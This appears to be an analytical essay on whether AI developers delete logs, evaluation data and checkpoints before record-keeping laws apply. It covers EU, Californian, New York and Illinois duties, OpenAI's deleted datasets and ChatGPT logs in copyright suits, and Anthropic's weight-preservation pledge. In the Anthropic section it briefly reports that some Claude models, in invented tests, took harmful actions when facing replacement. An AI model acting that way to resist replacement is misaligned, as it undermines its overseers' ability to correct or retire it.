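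The government replied that the public interest in protecting the Great Barrier Reef, wildlife and the climate outweighed these rights, and that early clearing would otherwise make the reforms less effective. Officials added that nobody would be convicted or fined for interim clearing, and that a landholder could ask a tribunal to review a notice.

The strongest point in this reply is that landholders had warning. Most objections to retroactive laws concern people who could not have known the rule when they acted. From the day a bill was introduced, Queensland landholders could read it, look up their property on the proposed map and wait. The argument is less persuasive for the 2016 bill, because landholders had to put their plans on hold for five months, without compensation, for a rule that parliament then rejected. This objection is much weaker when the interim period lasts two months,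 as in 2018, and it would be weaker still if a bill set a date on which the threat of retroactive application expired.

Opposition members of the committee argued that landholders who preserve trees for the public good deserve payment. The department pointed to a A$150 million package from 2004, when the state ended broadscale clearing. The package paid 1,466 landholders up to A$100,000 each. But that money went to people affected by an earlier law, and some landholders restricted in 2018 may have received none of it.

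The criminal statutes applied only to destruction after they took effect. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so section 1519 could not have applied to Andersen. Critics worry instead that people can't tell when an ordinary clear-out becomes a crime. Kernell made this argument, and the court rejected it because the statute punishes only those who intend to obstruct. That requirement protects honest managers only if juries can tell an ordinary clear-out from an attempt to obstruct.

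Backdating would need changes to work for records. A landholder can obey a restoration notice by replanting trees, but an office can't restore shredded notebooks. A legislature would first have to pass a short law that only banned destroying existing files while it debated who should see them. California's SB 16 had no such ban before its start date, and a court had to step in to protect Inglewood's files. The fairness objection is weaker for a ban on shredding, because keeping old files temporarily takes up some storage space, whereas a farmer who can't clear a field may lose a year's crop.

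## Which AI records the law requires firms to keep, and from when

The European Union and several American states now require AI developers to document their systems and disclose some of what they know about them. Legislators passed most of these laws months or years before the duties began. None of the laws described here includes a general ban on deleting existing records before the duties begin, so developers have had time to delete unfavorable ones.

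### What a developer holds

A usage log is a record of what users sent to an AI system and what it returned. Users can usually see their own conversations, and a business that connects its software to a model can keep a copy of what it sends and receives. Only the developer can see patterns across all users, such as how often a chatbot gave dangerous advice.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a series of steps, such as running programs or visiting websites. An agent trace is a record of those steps, the tools the agent used and the reasoning it wrote. A website's log might show that an agent tried to sign in forty times one night, but the agent's written reasoning would appear only in the trace.

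Evaluation data consists of the test items, model outputs, scores and settings behind a claim about a model's abilities or safety. Some test items are public, and outside evaluators may keep their own results, but when a firm tests its own model, it usually has the only copy of the outputs. Readers of the published score can't tell whether the firm ran the test once or chose the best of ten attempts.

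Developers also keep records of where their training data came from and what they filtered out. Data sellers have copies of their contracts, and anyone can visit the same public websites, though the pages may have changed. Reports of safety incidents usually start as internal notes, and a regulator has a copy only if the firm files one.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, at one point in training or at release. If the developer publishes the parameters, many outsiders will have copies of the released version. Otherwise the copies normally stay on storage that the developer owns or rents. Checkpoints are unusually useful as evidence because researchers can run new tests on them, including tests that did not exist when the developer trained the model.

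Checkpoints are also expensive to store. At two bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes. Saving one every hour for two months would produce 1,440 checkpoints and fill almost 3 petabytes, so a developer has an obvious innocent reason to delete most of them.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The strictest record-keeping rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants and some AI in medical devices. The European Commission's online *Article 12* page states that these systems must be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that are useful for purposes such as spotting risks and monitoring the system. A log could arguably meet that standard without containing the full text of every exchange.

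Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* text requires providers, the firms that develop and market these systems, to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must also choose a period that suits the system's purpose, so six months won't always be enough. Both duties cover only logs under the firm's control, which could cause disputes when one company runs the software and another stores its logs.

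Firms must keep documentation much longer than logs of a system's use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* gives a period of 10 years after the system goes on the market. The documents include the technical file, which must contain test logs and signed test reports. A firm that complied fully would therefore still have evidence of how it tested a hiring tool long after deleting the logs of how the tool treated particular applicants.

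These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators said that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For hiring tools, the change added 16 months to the period before the duties apply.

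The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. For example, a firm that sells its first copy of a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies without keeping the required logs, while a rival that launches in January 2028 must keep them. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities are meant to use.

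This gives firms a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged, much as Queensland landholders hurried to certify property maps that let them clear trees later. The exemption may be less useful for software than for land, because a vendor that wants to improve its product will eventually have to change the design. Vendors also have commercial reasons to launch quickly, so a rush of launches in autumn 2027 would not necessarily be an attempt to use the exemption.

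### An order to keep records

The Omnibus gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act, a new power similar to a legal hold. The Office may order a firm to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. The power covers most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Firms that disobey risk a fine.

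The AI Office does not appear to need an open investigation before it issues such an order. That makes the power broader than the usual American preservation duty, which depends on an expected lawsuit or investigation. However, the AI Office probably could not use it in 2026 to protect records relevant only to a duty that starts in December 2027, because there is no compliance to assess yet. The AI Office would also have to know enough about a firm's files to act before the firm deleted them.

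### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and developers build chatbots and agents on it. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of these models must document how they train and test them, including the results of their evaluations. They must give this documentation to regulators on request and publish a summary of the content used for training.

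Article 53 sets no retention period. Providers must keep the documentation "up-to-date", which they could do by overwriting the old version each time the model changed. The documentation must include evaluation results, but the article does not expressly require providers to keep every output behind them. Providers that release a model's parameters under an open-source licence are exempt from the technical documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still provide the training summary.

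Systemic risk is the possibility of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold now under review. RGPD's *Article 55* also requires providers to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and to track, document and report serious incidents.

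The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the missing retention periods. Signatories agree to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for 10 years after the model goes on the market. For models with systemic risk, they also agree to keep descriptions of their evaluations for 10 years and incident documentation for at least five, and to give the AI Office a few random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more if it asks. A signatory that had deleted all its raw outputs could not provide more samples.

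But the Code binds only those who sign it. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Providers that do not sign must show that they comply by other adequate means, and it is unclear whether the AI Office would insist on the same retention periods.

### Older models and missing information

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, *Article 111* gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. By that deadline they must describe training that may have taken place years earlier. They can't do this without old records, so the Act has retroactive effect.

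Providers use the Commission's template for the training summary to list the main datasets and, for material scraped from the web, the most heavily used domains. The accompanying notice allows providers of older models to leave out information that, despite their best efforts, is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they state and justify the gap.

The allowance is reasonable, because a developer that trained a model in 2021 could not have known what information a template would require in 2025. But it also reduces the consequences of having no records. A provider that discarded its list of scraped websites in 2022 and one that discarded it in 2026 could both report that the information was unavailable. The second provider should fail the best-efforts requirement, since destroying a list as a deadline approaches is hard to describe as an effort to supply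 it, but the AI Office would first have to find out when the deletion happened.

A better rule would require the provider to state the date it lost the information and why. This would be easy for an honest provider, but a provider that had deleted records after August 2024 would have to admit it or lie.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. It applies to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days.

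Developers may redact these publications to protect matters such as trade secrets, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule covers only what a developer chose to write in the document, so it doesn't cover test outputs that never appeared in a draft. The state receives the incident reports, but the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist can't use that act to obtain them.

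AB 2013, which took effect on the same day, requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data, including its sources and when they collected it. The governor signed the law in September 2024, but it covers systems released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022. Developers had 15 months after the signing to prepare descriptions of old datasets, and the records needed to make those descriptions accurate could have been lost in that time. The law sets no retention period for those records.

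### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed it in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and amendments followed in March 2026. Developers have about a year and a half to prepare between the first vote and the effective date.

The legislature's 2025 bill would have been unusually useful for preserving evaluation data. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, and to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also describes a duty to keep documentation of the safety protocol for five years and show unredacted versions to state officials.

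The amendments removed at least part of this. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's but kept several original provisions. New York no longer requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The clause on repeatable tests has no counterpart in California's law, so it was probably removed. It is less certain whether the amendments kept the five-year rule for protocols, which resembles California's rule for redacted information.

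New York could still add record-keeping duties without another vote in the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. A draft rule on test records could start another period in which firms anticipate a duty that does not yet apply.

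### Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Its legislature passed the requirement, SB 315, on 29 May 2026, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. Audits start a year after the law takes effect or 90 days after a firm first qualifies as a large frontier developer (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), whichever is later.

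The law requires a developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The state agency and the attorney general receive only a redacted copy. The requirement to keep the report does not by itself cover the logs and test results that the auditor examined.

Audits may still encourage firms to keep more records. A developer that claims to have followed its safety framework will need evidence to show the auditor, which gives it more reason to keep records of tests that went well than of those that did not. The most useful evidence in an audit would be a list of the tests the developer had started, because the auditor could then ask for any missing results.

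Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the law also requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, summaries of risks from their internal use of frontier models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

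### Duties and dates

| Record | Duty | Start date | Length of retention | Does it reach earlier material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk systems | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | No, and systems already on the market are exempt unless significantly changed |
| Documentation of high-risk systems, including test logs | EU AI Act, Article 18 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 10 years after marketing | Yes for a newly marketed system, since the file covers its earlier testing |
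| Documentation of general-purpose models | EU AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | None in the Article; 10 years under the Code | Yes |
| Summary of training content | EU AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | None for the underlying records | Yes, but providers may justify gaps for older models |
| Adversarial tests and serious incidents, for models with systemic risk | EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | None in the Article; 10 years for evaluation descriptions and five for incidents under the Code | Unclear for past incidents |
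| Description of training data | California AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | None | Yes, for systems released since 2022 |
| Unredacted safety framework and model reports | California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Five years for redacted information | No |
| Safety framework | New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Five years before amendment; now uncertain | Probably not |
| Audit report | Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | While the model is deployed, plus five years | The report is new, but an auditor may ask for older records |
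| Usage logs and agent traces outside high-risk systems | No general duty in these laws | None | None | No |
| Checkpoints | No express duty in these laws | None | None | No |

### Open anticipation periods

As of December 2026, New York's law is the next to take effect, in a matter of weeks. California's law has required similar publications for a year, so a developer covered by both laws gains little by deleting anything before New York's takes effect.

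The period for older general-purpose models deserves more attention because it runs until August 2027 and the new duty requires information about the past. In the model of record deletion, the chance that a new duty covers old records (r) is therefore close to 1. Regulators are less likely to ask about a particular dataset, but the provider's loss could be large if its answer helped a copyright owner sue. The Act does not address models that a provider withdraws before the deadline, so a provider might argue that it no longer has to document them.

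For high-risk systems, deleting today's logs achieves little, because the new rules don't require firms to keep logs made before the rules apply. But a firm that plans to launch a medical AI product in late 2028 will need a technical file with reports on tests it may be running now. If it discards a bad result in 2026 and repeats the test, the later file may look complete. Firms also repeat tests for ordinary reasons, such as a fault in the data, so the discarded result would be weak evidence of motive without a note explaining the decision.

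Illinois audits start in January 2028, about 19 months after the legislature's vote. It is unclear how far back the first auditors will look. If developers expect them to examine only the preceding year, they will see little benefit in deleting records from 2026 early.

### Checkpoints and other gaps

Several of these laws cover model parameters but do not require anyone to preserve them. According to Skadden, the Illinois law requires a developer's framework to cover how the developer secures unreleased parameters against unauthorised modification or transfer. California has a similar rule. Both rules address theft and tampering, so they do not prevent an authorised manager from deleting an old checkpoint.

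A regulator or a court might still require a firm to keep a checkpoint. The AI Office's power covers "all data and documents" needed to assess compliance, which could plausibly include one. A lawsuit over a model's behaviour could also create a preservation duty. But each requirement depends on a particular dispute or order, and the developer may have deleted the relevant version before that arises.

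European law also has a gap for models that never reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before marketing. A developer could therefore find dangerous behaviour in a prototype and delete the prototype and its test results, with no duty under the Act to document either. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as covered if a firm uses it internally for work essential to a product or service that the firm provides to others. The American laws reach somewhat further, since the internal-use summaries that Illinois requires can cover frontier models the public has never used.

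These laws also set no general retention period for ordinary chatbot conversations or agent traces, unless the system counts as high-risk. An incident report may describe what an agent did, but a later investigator would need the trace to check the description.

### Data protection law

The law also limits how long firms may keep records about people. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, organisations may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, and people can ask for their data to be erased. Chat logs often contain names, medical worries and details about people who never used the chatbot, so a firm would find it hard to justify keeping every conversation indefinitely in case a regulator wants it.

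This principle can limit the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, which applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Under Article 26 of the Act, police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use if a judge or other authority refuses permission.

Tests for bias create a harder conflict. A firm may need data on people's ethnicity or health to find out whether its system treats groups differently. The Act allows firms to use such data under strict conditions, and the Omnibus extends the permission to more systems and models. One condition is that the firm must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later auditor can read the results but may be unable to repeat the test on the same data.

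Privacy law allows organisations to keep personal data when another law requires it, and the right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. But a firm can't rely on a duty that doesn't yet apply, so during an anticipation period it would need another justification for keeping the data, such as investigating misuse. The maximum fines also give firms a slight incentive to delete, because breaking the basic privacy principles can lead to a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for most breaches of the AI Act.

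A developer that deletes chat logs during an anticipation period may therefore be following the law. Privacy is a weaker reason for deleting scores, model settings or staff-written test questions, since these rarely identify anyone. For agent traces, the strength of the privacy reason depends on the task. A trace from a simulated task may contain no personal data, while one from an agent that managed someone's inbox could contain a great deal.

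Privacy is a more debatable reason for deleting checkpoints. Models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data, and the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A developer could cite this conclusion to justify deleting an old checkpoint, but the justification would be more convincing if the developer had also stopped using newer models trained on the same data.

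Firms can often satisfy both kinds of law by separating the records. A developer might remove names from a sample of conversations, keep the sample for safety research and delete the rest on schedule. Removing names doesn't always prevent identification, particularly when someone has described an unusual illness or job.

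## What AI developers have deleted and kept

No court ruling, court filing or company statement described here shows an AI developer deleting records to escape a coming regulatory duty. The best-documented deletions concern copyright. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, deleted two collections of pirated books about a year before authors sued it, and it kept deleting ChatGPT conversations after newspapers sued it. Outsiders know about both because the plaintiffs could demand evidence.

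### The pirated books

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen). OpenAI turned the books into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, gives this account as background to a ruling in the authors' lawsuit.

The authors asked for the datasets soon after suing. In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company had stopped training on them in late 2021 and had deleted them "due to their non-use". The lawyers repeated this to the court in April.

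In a later letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said it had recovered the versions used to train GPT-3 and given them to the authors, and that the GPT-3.5 versions were subsets of these. The authors say the recovered versions are incomplete. Some of the original downloads also seem to be missing. OpenAI says this is because it either did not keep one employee's files at the time or did not move them to its new cloud system.

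Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection to Discovery Order* (2025) argues that OpenAI was hiding evidence when it deleted two training datasets, which staff had called LibGen1 and LibGen2. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 called them Books1 and Books2 and described them only as collections of books from the internet. The memorandum states that these are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has ever deleted, and that OpenAI consulted its outside litigation lawyers first. It also disputes OpenAI's stated reason for the deletion, claiming that OpenAI was still using the datasets at the time.

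### The dispute over OpenAI's reasons

In January 2025 the authors' lawyers questioned Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer at OpenAI, under oath. He testified that lawyers had taken part in the decision to delete the datasets, but OpenAI's counsel told him not to say more because the reasons were privileged. In May the company told the court that it wasn't stopping the authors from asking about non-use. In June it withdrew its two 2024 letters and filed versions without the words "due to non-use". By the end of July it was saying that it couldn't give any reasons without revealing legal advice.

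Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, ordered OpenAI in October 2025 to hand over most of the disputed internal messages, including some about the deletion, because they did not qualify as legal advice (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025)). In November she ruled that OpenAI had also lost its privilege over messages with its in-house lawyers. She found that it had disclosed one reason for the deletion while hiding the rest, and had kept changing its position. She also thought that by denying wilful infringement, OpenAI was claiming good faith, which the authors were entitled to test. After privately reading a sample of the documents, she wrote that the messages were "likely probative of willfulness" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025)).

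OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. Stein said at a January 2026 hearing that OpenAI's changes of position were "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But on 6 February he set aside Wang's order and restored the privilege.

Stein reasoned that OpenAI had not given up its privilege by using the words "due to non-use", because they did not reveal what any lawyer had advised. He thought OpenAI had expressed itself badly at times and had wrongly stopped Trinh from answering a question about non-privileged facts, but had consistently claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers. He also reasoned that denying wilful infringement, which the authors have to prove, is different from claiming to have believed its conduct was lawful.

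To keep the messages secret, OpenAI promised not to argue at trial that it believed in good faith that its conduct was legal. The promise matters because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, while a defendant that proves good faith may pay as little as $200. At the higher rate, the 194 works in the authors' latest motion would cost OpenAI about $29 million. The authors are also suing on behalf of many other writers, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025) puts the possible total in the billions.

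Both judges declined to apply the crime-fraud exception, which courts had used against British American Tobacco in Australia and Meta in Washington. Wang pointed out that any advice about deleting the books came after OpenAI had downloaded them, so it could not have helped with the downloading. Stein thought her conclusion especially sound because OpenAI had handed over recovered copies. He also agreed with her that the authors had not alleged enough facts to support their spoliation claim.

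### What the deletion suggests about motive

OpenAI told the court that its reasons for removing the datasets "were based on legal advice". This statement is strong evidence that legal risk motivated the deletion, but a lawyer might advise deleting pirated books either to stop breaking the law or to get rid of proof of having broken it.

The first part of the four-part test concerns what OpenAI expected in July 2022. In 2019, OpenAI had told the US Patent and Trademark Office that the law on training AI with copyrighted works was substantially uncertain. The authors suing OpenAI treat this as a sign that it foresaw lawsuits. OpenAI replies that legal uncertainty does not create a duty to preserve records. It also says it deleted the books a full year before anyone sued over them and before it had decided to launch ChatGPT.

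That may be a good answer to the charge of spoliation, but deletion can count as pre-emptive even when a claim is only expected. If OpenAI did consult litigation lawyers, somebody was probably thinking about a lawsuit, although companies also ask such lawyers how to avoid one.

If OpenAI has never deleted another training dataset, deleting these two datasets was a clear departure from its earlier practice. The deletion was also selective, since both came from a pirate site.

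Non-use alone is a weak explanation, because OpenAI had presumably stopped using other old datasets by 2022 and apparently kept them. A more plausible innocent reason is that it no longer wanted to possess pirated books. OpenAI points out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a similar case against another AI developer, some of the same lawyers argued that hoarding pirated books was itself infringement. The judge in that case faulted Anthropic for storing the books permanently. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025) notes that deleting datasets after training would fit his approach. His 2025 ruling came too late to influence OpenAI's decision, but the company's lawyers could have foreseen the argument.

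A developer that only wanted to stop holding pirated books could still have kept a dated list of the titles and their sources. If OpenAI made such a list before July 2022, that would support the explanation that it only wanted to stop holding the books, while internal messages about hiding the source would support the authors.

The deletion has not stopped the authors from showing that OpenAI copied their books. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, states that the defendants do not dispute the copying but argue that it was fair use, an exception to copyright. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) also asks the court to decide the case without a trial. Missing records could still matter to how many books OpenAI is found to have taken and whether it knew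 that this was illegal.

### ChatGPT conversations after the Times sued

The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on millions of articles and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Usage logs could show how often this happened. Four weeks later the newspaper reminded OpenAI to preserve those logs.

OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage, according to News Plaintiffs (2026), the joint name in court for the Times and other publishers suing the company. The deleted conversations included those that users had chosen to delete and those in "Temporary Chat", a ChatGPT mode that doesn't save conversations to the user's history.

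When the publishers asked for a preservation order in January 2025, OpenAI objected that such an order would be disproportionate and contrary to its retention policies (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*). In May, Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to preserve and separately store all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on.

The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, saying the order would force it to disregard its legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations, but she refused. In June, OpenAI (2025) told Stein that the order ignored users' decisions about their privacy and that no evidence justified such a broad order, but he refused to overturn it.

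The order applied for about four and a half months. The two sides agreed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) that OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025 but had to keep the logs it had already set aside. Conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK were exempt from the requirement to keep those logs (MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025)). OpenAI also had to keep saving output from certain accounts chosen by agreement.

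For months, an order in one copyright case required OpenAI to keep far more than the AI laws do, since none of them sets a general retention period for ordinary chatbot conversations. A general retention rule would have the same drawback as the order, which covered deleted ChatGPT conversations about private matters such as illness or divorce, even if they had nothing to do with newspapers.

### The 20 million conversations

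The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted this as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over all 20 million. It said "99.99%" of them were irrelevant (eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*). It wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concerns a pretext.

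Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs. She doubted that OpenAI would have paid to remove identifying details from every conversation if it had never meant to hand them all over. Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, finding that she had given enough weight to privacy (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026)).

By then OpenAI had delivered the conversations, but with more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. It had made the redactions with an AI tool and described the result as "intentionally robust". The tool had removed far more than names, though one set to be cautious about privacy could do that by accident. Wang called the data unusable, and in late January OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

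In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles. She put off deciding whether to punish OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

The publishers filed a longer request for sanctions in July. They allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of ChatGPT conversations after the Times sued, along with nearly all the logs from businesses that connect their own software to its models. They also say it compressed tens of billions more conversations, making them unsearchable.

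According to News Plaintiffs, the deletions continued after the May 2025 order and removed about 5% of the 20 million conversations chosen for the sample, so OpenAI had to replace them. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers argue that the replacements made the sample less useful, because ChatGPT had looked up articles online in too few of them. Wang said at a hearing in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

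The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer, swore in May 2025 that the company had no system for searching a large set of logs for particular content. The publishers say his testimony in April 2026 showed that OpenAI already had 78 million conversations with identifying details removed, and had searched conversations for their articles. OpenAI had told the court that the 78 million were only copies from the same pool that the sample of 20 million represented.

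OpenAI opposed the news outlets' sanctions motion in August 2026. It accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", and said it had spent millions of dollars on discovery (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026)).

### Routine deletion or evasion?

OpenAI knew about the lawsuit, so its deletions after December 2023 were not pre-emptive with respect to the Times's claims. The court has to decide whether they were spoliation, and the test of motive is still useful for that.

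OpenAI did not obviously depart from its earlier practice. The complaint is that it kept its normal deletion routine when it should have suspended it, much as Google left its chat setting in place after Epic sued. There is also little sign that OpenAI chose which conversations to delete, since users made many of those choices. But users don't delete at random. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might have been more likely than most to delete the conversation.

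Privacy is a better reason for deletion in OpenAI's case than in most of the corporate cases. OpenAI had promised users to delete their conversations on request, and European law gives people a right to request deletion. Google's executives, by contrast, had explained their chat setting partly as protection against lawsuits.

But privacy does not fully explain why OpenAI lost a twentieth of the selected sample. OpenAI could have saved the sample once it had agreed to produce it, especially since it was removing the identifying details anyway. The loss looks at best like a failure to stop the deletion software. The publishers want the court to find that the logs would have shown ChatGPT reproducing their articles on a large scale, and to tell the jury so. They would have to show that OpenAI meant to deprive them of the logs to get that finding under the rule on lost electronic evidence.

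### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to preserve its models' weights, the parameters saved in a checkpoint, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* covers every model it has released to the public and every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on.

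The promise doesn't guarantee that anyone can use the models. Anthropic says it has to retire old models because the cost of keeping them available to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing them costs much less, since fifty released models would take up a small fraction of the space needed for hourly checkpoints from one long training run.

Anthropic gives four reasons for limiting the harm from retirement:

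- In invented test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will reduce this risk.
- Some users prefer older models.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic considers the most speculative reason.

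Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep the transcript with the weights. It tested this on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers were broadly neutral about its retirement and included a request for a standard interview process. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full procedure (Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

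None of the four reasons is about keeping evidence for regulators or courts, although the weights could be used that way. New tests on a retired model would partly replace lost evaluation data but would not show what Anthropic's own tests had found or what its staff knew.

Anthropic's promise to keep model weights doesn't cover models that it neither released nor used much internally. It could therefore still delete a prototype that behaved dangerously in testing, which is the kind of model an investigator might most want to see. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. The promise also doesn't cover intermediate checkpoints, usage logs or training data. It is voluntary, so Anthropic could change it, and it doesn't specify what would happen to the weights if the company closed.

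In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi welcomed these steps and said they went further than anything he had seen from other AI developers. This is one observer's impression. A developer can keep its old weights without promising to, so the lack of a promise is poor evidence that it deletes them. A promise also matters less when a developer publishes its weights.

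The test of motive hardly applies here, because Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models and can withdraw a model from use without deleting it. If Anthropic did delete a released model's weights, its promise would make it easy to prove that the company had departed from its stated practice. Other developers would be harder to judge without a published policy to compare with their conduct.

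### Copyright claims and safety rules

OpenAI deleted the pirated books in 2022, about two years before the AI Act entered into force and California's governor signed the state's law on describing training data. The later deletion of chat logs followed an existing routine and led to a dispute about a private lawsuit. Neither deletion is good evidence of how a developer would behave as a safety law approached.

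The incentives also differ. Records of pirated books can prove past infringement that carries damages for each work, so copyright holders have a strong reason to look for them. Safety rules mostly call for evaluation results and incident reports, which might embarrass a developer or delay a product even if the developer had done nothing illegal. Fewer people would have both a reason to look for missing test results and the legal power to demand them.

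A developer that destroyed its list of book sources to avoid a copyright claim would later struggle to describe those sources if a training-data law required it.

The lack of a proven case involving safety rules is weak evidence that pre-emptive deletion doesn't happen. The publishers suing OpenAI describe at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings in their attempt to learn what the company had kept and could search. No comparable lawsuit has given outsiders access to a developer's evaluation data.

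## How early deletion could arise with AI logs, evaluation data and checkpoints

There is very little direct evidence about whether AI developers delete records before safety rules apply, so the scenarios below are hypothetical. They are based on what the economic models and the cases of landowners, police departments and companies suggest about early deletion.

A developer has the most reason to delete records that it no longer needs, that could embarrass it and that nobody else has. Logs, evaluation data and checkpoints differ on all three points, and some would be much easier than others to delete unnoticed.

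### Logs and agent traces

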